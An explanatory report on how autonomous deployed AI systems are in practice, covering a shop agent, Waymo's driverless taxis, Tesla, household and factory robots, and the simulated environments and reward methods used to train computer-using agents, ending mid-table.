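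The accounts make it hard to measure how much people helped. In the first trial, Claudius paid for restocking but got advice for free, although advice is the help that matters most for judging autonomy. Suppose a shop earns a weekly margin of $300 on its goods and spends $100 on tokens, for an apparent profit of $200. If a person also works eight hours a week correcting the agent, at $30 an hour, the shop actually loses $40.

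Some corrections never appear in the agent's records. The clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back room, because going there would leave the shop floor unattended. A fair test of autonomy would have to count those decisions too, so evaluators would need to ask the staff as well as read the agent's logs.

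## Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can injure strangers who never agreed to deal with it, whereas a shop agent's mistakes mostly cost its owner money. The taxi also acts too fast for anyone to review its decisions first. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading example, and carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. In November 2026, a spokesperson said it was making over half a million trips a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

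### The driving levels

Engineers and regulators usually describe driverless taxis with a six-level scale from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. SAE International (2016) specified in an earlier edition that the task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who enters a destination is not driving.

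The levels also depend on who provides the "fallback" if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The fallback can be taking over the driving or reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop at the side of the road.

| Level | Who drives | Who provides the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Person | Person | – |
| 1: Driver assistance | Person, while the system either steers or controls speed | Person | Set conditions |
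| 2: Partial automation | System steers and controls speed, person watches the road | Person, at any moment | Set conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | Person, when the system requests it | Set conditions |
| 4: High automation | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

A level 2 system may steer for hours, but the driver must be ready to take over "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. It remains a level 2 system even if the driver looks away. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that the levels describe responsibility, not how advanced the sensors are.

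Levels 2 and 4 are therefore different products. A carmaker can sell a level 2 system that works on most roads and occasionally makes a dangerous mistake, because the buyer is there to watch the road and correct it. The buyer gets a less tiring drive but no free time. A level 4 operator can't rely on anyone in the car to step in, so its system has to detect its own failures and stop safely. However, the operator can limit the car to streets and weather it handles well. A level 2 car that can cross a continent still needs a person to supervise it, even though it may be more versatile than a driverless level 4 car confined to one suburb.

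### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo reaches driverless service in a new place through several overlapping stages:

1. **Mapping.** Waymo picks an area and maps its streets in detail. Its plan for Germany, which Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes, begins this way.
2. **Simulation.** Engineers test the software on situations too dangerous to stage. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.
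3. **Miles with a driver.** Specialist drivers sit at the wheel while the software drives on local roads.
4. **A safety case.** Waymo sets out a formal argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument breaks the possible hazards down, sets a standard for each and presents the test results.
5. **Limited service.** Waymo admits riders gradually. It did this in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).
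6. **Expansion.** Waymo enlarges the area, with a regulator's approval where the law requires it. California's approved wider service in August, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

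Waymo repeats part of this work for every software release, since a change that improves one behaviour can worsen another. It also writes the safety case and sets the standards itself, so outsiders have to judge the system mainly by how it performs on the road.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its taxis with human drivers. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

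| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on only about three serious crashes, inferred from the published figures, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between roughly 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

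The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. One likely reason is that even a well-driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

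Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also adjusted the injury figure upwards because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

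Differences in the human benchmark also explain much of the variation between cities. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, but the human rate is far higher in San Francisco.

The analysis is not fully independent because Waymo did it, but federal rules require the company to report these crashes, other researchers can download the data, and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models, so the age of Waymo's cars doesn't explain the difference.

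The average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has limited mileage, and doesn't report deaths separately. Americans drive about 80 million miles per road death, so even 271 million miles would produce only three or four deaths at the national average.

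### What remote staff do

Waymo's software can send a question to a person when a situation is ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual pattern, where the question might be which lane they close. The person sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. They can answer the question, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a proposed path.

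The software keeps driving while it waits for advice, and it can reject that advice. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This is remote assistance, unlike teleoperation, in which a remote person controls the steering and brakes.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026 and published the replies. Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any time for over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They took requests from a shared queue rather than watching particular cars, and usually spent only seconds on each request. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police.

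Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 trips a week, so staff time averages less than two minutes per trip, even counting the time they spend waiting.

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo told Markey that requests for help per mile had fallen and that its software resolves most of them before anyone answers, but it withheld the numbers as trade secrets. The report argues that the public needs this information to judge how autonomous the cars are.

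Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

### When the cars failed

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests piled up and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended service in the area.

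A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about eight people are busy on average. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car an hour, they need 83 people, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stopped cars can also trap each other, as a comment from Stanford CIS noted, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

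Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less hesitation. It also revised its emergency plans and its confirmation rules, which dated from its early, more cautious deployment.

After a software update, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces this to a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, so it sometimes classified the stationary car as being in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. It knew of no collisions.

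Illegal passing continued after the update. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes in all (Michigan Public, 2025), and five of its reports concerned incidents after Waymo announced the fix, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a remote worker's mistake led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car had stopped for the bus and sent the worker, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

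The incident exposes a weakness in the assurance that the software can reject bad advice. The software can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a factual question that it could not confidently answer itself.

Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned conditions that the cars handled badly:

- After an empty car drove into a flooded Texas road in April, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, as ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reported. While it worked on a permanent repair, it used weather limits and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads likely to flood (NHTSA, 2026).
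- In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) because the software could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The flood restrictions show an advantage of level 4: an operator that can't yet fix a weakness can stop sending cars where it matters.

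Crash statistics leave out some of the harm such failures can do. For example, someone could die because a driverless taxi delayed an ambulance, even if there was no collision. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get into the Waymo and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

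### Is a Waymo autonomous?

The driving is autonomous by the four questions used for software agents. A passenger chooses the destination, the software chooses how to get there, and its steering and braking take effect before anyone checks them. Remote staff can't prevent an imminent collision because they take seconds to answer. The low crash rate is therefore mostly due to the software, although advice from remote staff may help by keeping cars out of confusing situations. The crash rate is for cars with remote support, and nobody has published one for cars without it.

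The service as a whole still depends on people. Some trips would stall if nobody answered the car's request for help, and in the January incident a person's answer determined what the car did. "A thin form of centaur mode" fairly describes those moments, except that the software decides when to involve the person and makes the final decision. An outside audit in 2025 confirmed that Waymo's practice fits the industry's definition of remote assistance, but that definition doesn't limit how often a car may ask for help. Few people would call the cars autonomous if they asked at every other junction, so Markey is right to want to know how often they ask.

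### Tesla, and the problem of watching

Tesla's driver-assistance system, "Full Self-Driving", requires constant human supervision. Tesla also runs a separate taxi service. Newsio (2025) reported in December 2025 that the taxis still had human drivers or safety supervisors on board. In March 2026, Tesla told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if "fully autonomous" means that no one needs to supervise. Tesla scheduled the unveiling of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, for September 2026. BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch* also describes a technical dispute in which Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo argues that driverless cars need several kinds of sensor to be safe at scale.

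Tesla's remote staff have more control over its cars than Waymo's staff have over theirs. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph. They could use this to clear a blocked road without waiting for a police officer, but it depends much more on a fast connection because a person is driving.

Supervising from inside the car is harder. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. At 40 mph, its driver watches it drive safely for 250 hours and then has a second or two to react. By then, the driver has learned from experience that watching is unnecessary, a problem similar to approval fatigue.

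A better system can therefore make the pair less safe:

| | Machine's mistakes | Driver misses | Uncorrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough system | One per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 miles |
| Smoother system | One per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | One per 50,000 miles |

The numbers are invented, but they show how inattention can outweigh a tenfold improvement in the machine. Safety improves again once the machine makes so few mistakes that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. Waymo's design avoids the stage in between because nobody has to stay alert for rare mistakes. Its remote staff still have to read each question carefully, and Waymo assesses them on speed as well as accuracy.

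### Must driverless cars spread slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. A system that performs well in tests may still be unreliable in use, and some failures appear only in real conditions. To expose the public to an unproven system responsibly, developers have to expand in stages and learn from each. On this view, they would have to introduce even a more capable model gradually.

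Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once every five million miles, so a new system would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. Showing the same for deaths, compared with the national average, would take about 240 million miles without a death. Simulation can reduce the risk of those miles, but it can't reliably include situations nobody has thought of. Waymo's problems with floods and construction zones fit this pattern, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company's cars keep meeting situations they have no scripted response to.

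Waymo has grown quickly in recent years. It had driven its first million driverless miles by early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and the total had doubled about eight times by June 2026. Weekly rides doubled to 500,000 in the year to March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The company expanded from six metropolitan areas in February (Waymo, 2026) to 14 cities in September. FutureSearch notes that the official figure for weekly rides has barely changed since March, but weekly miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to six million.

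Even so, six million miles a week is only about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would take about ten years to reach a tenth of the total. That is slow for software, and the growth would also require factories, depots and permits.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains the long wait before driverless service better than it predicts the pace afterwards. Much of what Waymo learned in Phoenix also applies in Denver, and every car can receive the same improved software, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. New conditions still require new evidence, and shared software also spreads mistakes. A single update spread the school-bus fault to the whole fleet, which is a reason to keep releasing changes in stages even when the cars are already safer than human drivers.

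## Robots in homes and factories

Robots that fold laundry or pack boxes have to handle objects, whereas driverless cars mostly have to avoid touching them. About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat fixed movements on parts that arrive in the same position every time. Developers now want robots that follow plain-language instructions and handle objects they have never seen. As of late 2026, the best can do a few well-practised tasks for hours without help, but they still fail often in unfamiliar homes. At least one company sells a home robot that relies on remote operators.

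### Why handling objects lags behind software work

A coding agent works with text, which a computer can copy, test and restore, but a robot has to control forces as well as positions. A wet glass slips if the robot grips it too weakly and breaks if the robot grips it too hard. A camera shows where the glass is but not how hard the fingers are pressing.

Rooms and objects also vary endlessly. The biggest challenge in robotics, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), is not agility but doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. (Physical Intelligence is an American company that develops AI models for robots.)

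Language models could learn from the text of the web, but robots have no comparable store of recorded movements. Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT said in July 2026 that robotics may have less than a ten-thousandth of the training data behind the leading language models, according to Dong's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Practice is also slow, because a robot that needs five minutes for each attempt can make only 12 an hour. Yao pointed out that one failure can destroy a part or even the whole machine.

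Small errors also tend to grow. If a gripper lands slightly off target, the robot faces a situation a little different from its training examples, so it is more likely to make another, larger mistake. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives this as the reason it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

### From camera images to joint movements

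Many of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence's model of that name controls a pair of robot arms:

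1. One camera between the arms and one on each wrist supply images. The robot also reports the current positions of its joints and grippers.
2. The model combines this information with an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and writes itself a short next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A separate part of the network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. The sequence specifies joint angles and gripper commands for every fiftieth of a second.
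4. The arms carry out the movements, and the model looks at new images and plans the next sequence.

According to The Robot Report, the model takes about 100 milliseconds to predict the next 50 steps. At 50 steps a second, that is one second of movement, so the model can plan much faster than the arms move. Another layer of software then converts the output into commands for the particular robot and keeps them within force and speed limits.

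Other companies divide the work differently. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow model that interprets the scene and the goal, and a fast one that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

### How an operator trains a robot to work alone

Developers can collect the missing examples through teleoperation. A person controls the robot to perform the task while a computer records the images and commands. The model then learns to predict which commands the person would give in each situation.

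Next, the model attempts the task while an operator watches, ready to take over when something goes wrong. The operator's corrections are especially useful as training data because they show how to recover from the model's own mistakes, which a person demonstrating the task well would rarely make. As the model improves, the operator has to take over less often.

But corrections work only if the operator notices the problem in time, and taking over disrupts the task. Corrections also do little to make the robot faster, and a model that only imitates people can do no better than its examples. Amin and colleagues therefore also had the robot practice and learn from its own attempts.

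To learn from an attempt, the model needs to know which actions helped. People first label each attempt a success or a failure. A second model, the value function, uses these labels to learn to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. The "advantage" of a stretch of movement is then

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken.

Suppose the value function estimates that 1,000 steps remain, and after one second, or 50 steps, it estimates 900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +50. If the robot fumbles instead and the estimate rises to 1,050, the advantage is −100. This helps locate mistakes that cause trouble only later. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle may not fail until it tries to insert it, but a good value function raises its estimate of the steps remaining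 as soon as the robot grips it badly.

The training procedure labels each action "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage, and always labels human corrections positive. The model learns from both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, its software always supplies the "positive" label, which steers the model towards the kind of action that previously led to quick success.

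### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested the method on four main tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within the time limit. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it rises with both speed and reliability. They compared the model with an earlier version of itself that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet practised.

| Task | Time limit | Data from practice | Change in throughput | Final success rate |
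|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | About 50% higher | Over 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 attempts without corrections, 287 with | More than doubled | Under 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts without corrections, 429 with | More than doubled | Over 90% |
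| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

Failures fell by about half on the varied laundry and the espresso. For espresso, that implies a success rate of roughly 80% before practice. But Physical Intelligence announced that the espresso success rate more than doubled, which would mean it started below 50%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the smaller improvement is safer to rely on.

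The role of people in the box task is also uncertain. The paper's main text describes the 600 attempts in each round as the robot's own, but an appendix calls them demonstrations. If the appendix is right, people contributed more of the improvement.

Practice can also correct a specific mistake. In a separate test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

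### Tasks that robots do for hours

The best-documented long runs come from the same work. Amin and colleagues report that the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, though the company's announcement gives the times as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which would be 18 hours. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry over more than two hours in a home that was new to it. In a factory, it assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates.

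Physical Intelligence measured all of these results itself. An uninterrupted run can include failed attempts, since a robot with a 90% success rate can spoil one drink in ten and carry on with the next. The robot was a pair of arms on a fixed base, so it didn't have to walk or keep its balance. People still had to judge each training attempt and reset the scene afterward, so training was less autonomous than the finished robot.

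Physical Intelligence has since begun to let other companies use the same cycle of demonstrations, tests and further training. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a startup that spent four days teaching a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Another partner runs a wheel loader at a commercial site in Utah with no operator inside. These examples are promising, but the company chose the videos, so they are weaker evidence than the earlier trials. Most of the partners' robots received commands from models running in the cloud, and some had trouble with network connections.

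### A home robot with human operators

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoid robots may go to homes first. One of the first on sale is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026) reported on the Polish technology site CHIP that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with American deliveries due in late 2026. AI does some of the chores, and remote operators do the rest. In October, the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Such teleoperation gives people a much larger role than occasionally advising a driverless taxi.

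It is unclear how much NEO can do unaided. The press accounts describe the service but include no measurements of its performance. To judge the robot, a buyer would need to know what share of chores it finishes without an operator, how long they take and how often it breaks something, preferably from a source other than 1X.

Demonstration videos are weak evidence that a robot can act on its own. In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese site IT168, reports, citing a Wired interview, that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them live. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (Token Runner, 2026) covers ten videos by robot makers. Only three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing the robot acting by itself. One was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and Token Runner did not check the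 last, which was from 1X.

The price gives 1X a strong reason to use operators less. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 subscription pays for about 25 hours a month, less than an hour a day, before counting the cost of the robot. Meanwhile, the operators' work can supply training data from real homes. Customers have to accept that a stranger may see inside their home, and Mielnik mentions doubts about privacy.

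Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has provided better measurements of unaided housework. In September 2026, it published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and place it in a basket. According to Tencent Technology, partly finished chores earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety.

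Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) on three chores, the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reported. Figure had already trained them on these chores in other places, so the trials tested them in new homes with new objects, not on new tasks. Figure ran the test itself, although the evaluation was blind.

A success rate of 56% is good for unfamiliar homes but too low for someone who wants to leave the robot alone. If the robot completes each chore 56% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all three on only about 18% of visits. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, also sees a large gap between these results and dependable housework.

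### Factory work

A factory can make a robot's job much easier by presenting the same part in the same place thousands of times. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's robots positioned sheet metal for ten months and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. Sacra's *figure ai* reports that Figure then redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics to be more reliable and has since deployed 40 newer robots at the plant.

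The totals come from the companies involved and don't measure how much of the work the robots did unaided. A vehicle counts towards the 30,000 whether the robot worked alone or a technician had to restart it. To judge the robot's autonomy, an outsider would need the number of interventions per shift and how long each one took.

AGIBOT reports a 99.99% success rate on an electronics production line, again by its own measurement. Reliability matters on production lines because they repeat each operation so often. A robot that performs one operation every ten seconds does 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. It would fail 288 times a shift at 90% success, but only about once every three and a half shifts at 99.99%. AGIBOT's rate is for a narrow, repeated job, so it isn't comparable with Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes.

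Speed is an obstacle as well as reliability. In August, people were still faster than humanoid robots in factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Companies are expanding cautiously. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).

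### Why walking transfers from simulation better than folding

Robots can learn some skills without a human operator by practising in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a low-level movement controller that Figure trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then transferred directly to real robots. The method depends on "domain randomization", which means varying properties of the simulated world, such as friction or the weight of the robot's parts. A controller that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with a real robot, because the real robot is like one more variation.

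Walking suits this approach because engineers know the size and weight of the robot's parts, and its feet mostly press on hard ground. A simulator can approximate both fairly well. The robot can also correct a slight error with its next step, and falling in simulation doesn't cause any damage.

Soft and small things are harder to simulate. A towel can crumple in many ways, and how it moves depends on its fabric and how it is lying. An error of a millimetre can make a robot's fingers miss a small part. A robot that practises with slightly wrong physics may therefore learn a grip that works only in the simulation. Physical Intelligence's robots met similar difficulties in real tasks, where different fabrics behaved differently and flattened boxes stuck together. They learned to handle these problems through demonstrations and practice on real objects.

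### Will more data be enough?

Some companies think robots mainly need much more data, as language models did. The strongest evidence is a controlled comparison from Figure's 30-home test. Figure trained two versions of its model on the same chore recordings, but only one had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. That version succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. Figure also reports that performance rose predictably as it added more Index data. Dyna Robotics (2026) makes a similar claim for a model that learned from over a million hours of video filmed from people's own point of view.

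Yao expects the industry may need around 100 million hours of data before robots can handle everyday tasks without preparation. Figure says Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, collecting 100 million hours would take about five and a half years.

Others doubt that more data can solve the problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea "fundamentally flawed". The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that approaches that succeeded with language don't work for robots. On this view, current models do well on what they have seen but will probably fail on anything else. The Chinese technology site GeekPark (2026) reports that some of Figure's peers say its model doesn't really generalise.

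Early signs suggest that models can apply what they know to new situations, though with only partial success so far. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 model folded clothes with large industrial arms after seeing folding demonstrations only on much smaller ones. The model also nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training.

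Another weakness of video as training data is that it doesn't record force. Film of someone picking grapes shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and more footage wouldn't change that. Better touch sensors could help. The sensors in NEO's fingers can detect when a grape starts to slip, so the hand can support it from below instead of squeezing harder. Figure has added fingertip sensors and cameras in the palms. But good hands are not enough. Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

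Figure's comparison is good evidence that recordings of people help, because the two versions otherwise had the same design and training on the chores. It doesn't show that more recordings would raise 56% to 99%. Even with 100 million hours, Yao's target is only 70–80% success on common tasks, so robots would need something else to become reliable. Results from π∗0.6 suggest that practice could be part of the solution, since several hundred attempts at a task cut failures by about half. But the robot needed those attempts for each task, with people judging the results. That is practical for a café or a factory that repeats one job all day, but much less so for a household with fifty different chores.

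## How agents are trained to act without help

A software agent can practise in thousands of copies of the same computer at once, all reset by a program, whereas a robot practises slowly and needs a person to reset the scene. Developers use these copies to train agents to work for longer without help. Most agents still need help often. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

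### A spreadsheet task, step by step

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, describe 32,112 practice tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In one of the simplest, the agent has to add zeros to a list of employee numbers. The environment works like this:

1. A simulated computer runs LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program similar to Excel.
2. A script creates the starting state, a workbook with the employee numbers 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15 in its first column and nothing under the heading "Formatted ID" in the second.
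3. The instruction asks for a formula that pads each number to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042, using the spreadsheet's TEXT function.
4. The agent sees a screenshot and can click, drag, scroll, type, press keys, wait or end the task. It has at most 100 turns.
5. When the attempt ends, the verifier saves the file and inspects the formulas. It gives 0.4 points for the right formula in the first row, up to 0.3 for the right format in the other four rows, and up to 0.3 for formulas that refer to the right cells.
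6. The system resets the simulated computer to a clean copy for the next attempt.

An agent that fills in only the first row scores 0.46, and one that completes all five rows scores 1. The agent can use any menus or shortcuts, because the verifier checks only the finished file.

Real websites are hard for agents to practice on because they require log-ins, limit automated traffic and can't be reset to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues therefore built working copies of 94 web applications, including Slack, Gmail and Jira. A script can load any starting state into a copy, such as an empty inbox or a large backlog of messages, and each agent gets a private session.

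### Producing thousands of tasks

Writing one such task by hand takes an expert hours, so Wang and colleagues used AI agents instead. One agent wrote scripts for the starting state and for a correctly finished state. Another wrote the verifier without seeing those scripts, because an agent that wrote both would tend to check for its own way of building the file. A third ran the verifier on both states and had the others revise their work, for up to five rounds, until the starting state scored 0 and the finished state scored 1. Several language models then voted on the quality of each task and rejected about 3,100. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the rest, and the researchers removed another 1,278 that it could not solve or found trivial.

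Buying tasks is expensive. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and heard that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, 32,112 tasks would cost between $6.4 million and $64 million. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a copied website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack.

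Wang and colleagues trained two models, one with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 397 billion. The models first imitated 3,578 successful attempts by Claude, then practised on about a third of the tasks. Practice took five days per model and used 23,040 GPU-hours for the smaller and 61,440 for the larger. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $69,000 and $184,000.

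| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (mainly desktop programs) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |
| WebArena (websites not used in training) | 40.8% → 44.5% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The smaller model scored only about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after the imitation stage, so its improvement came during practice, though imitation may have made the practice more productive. Wang and colleagues did their largest runs only once, so some of the gains could be luck.

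### Learning by comparing attempts

A verifier's score says how well an attempt went, but the training procedure also needs to know whether that was good or bad for the task in question. Many developers find out by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. The best-known version of this method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each attempt, it calculates

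advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

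| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
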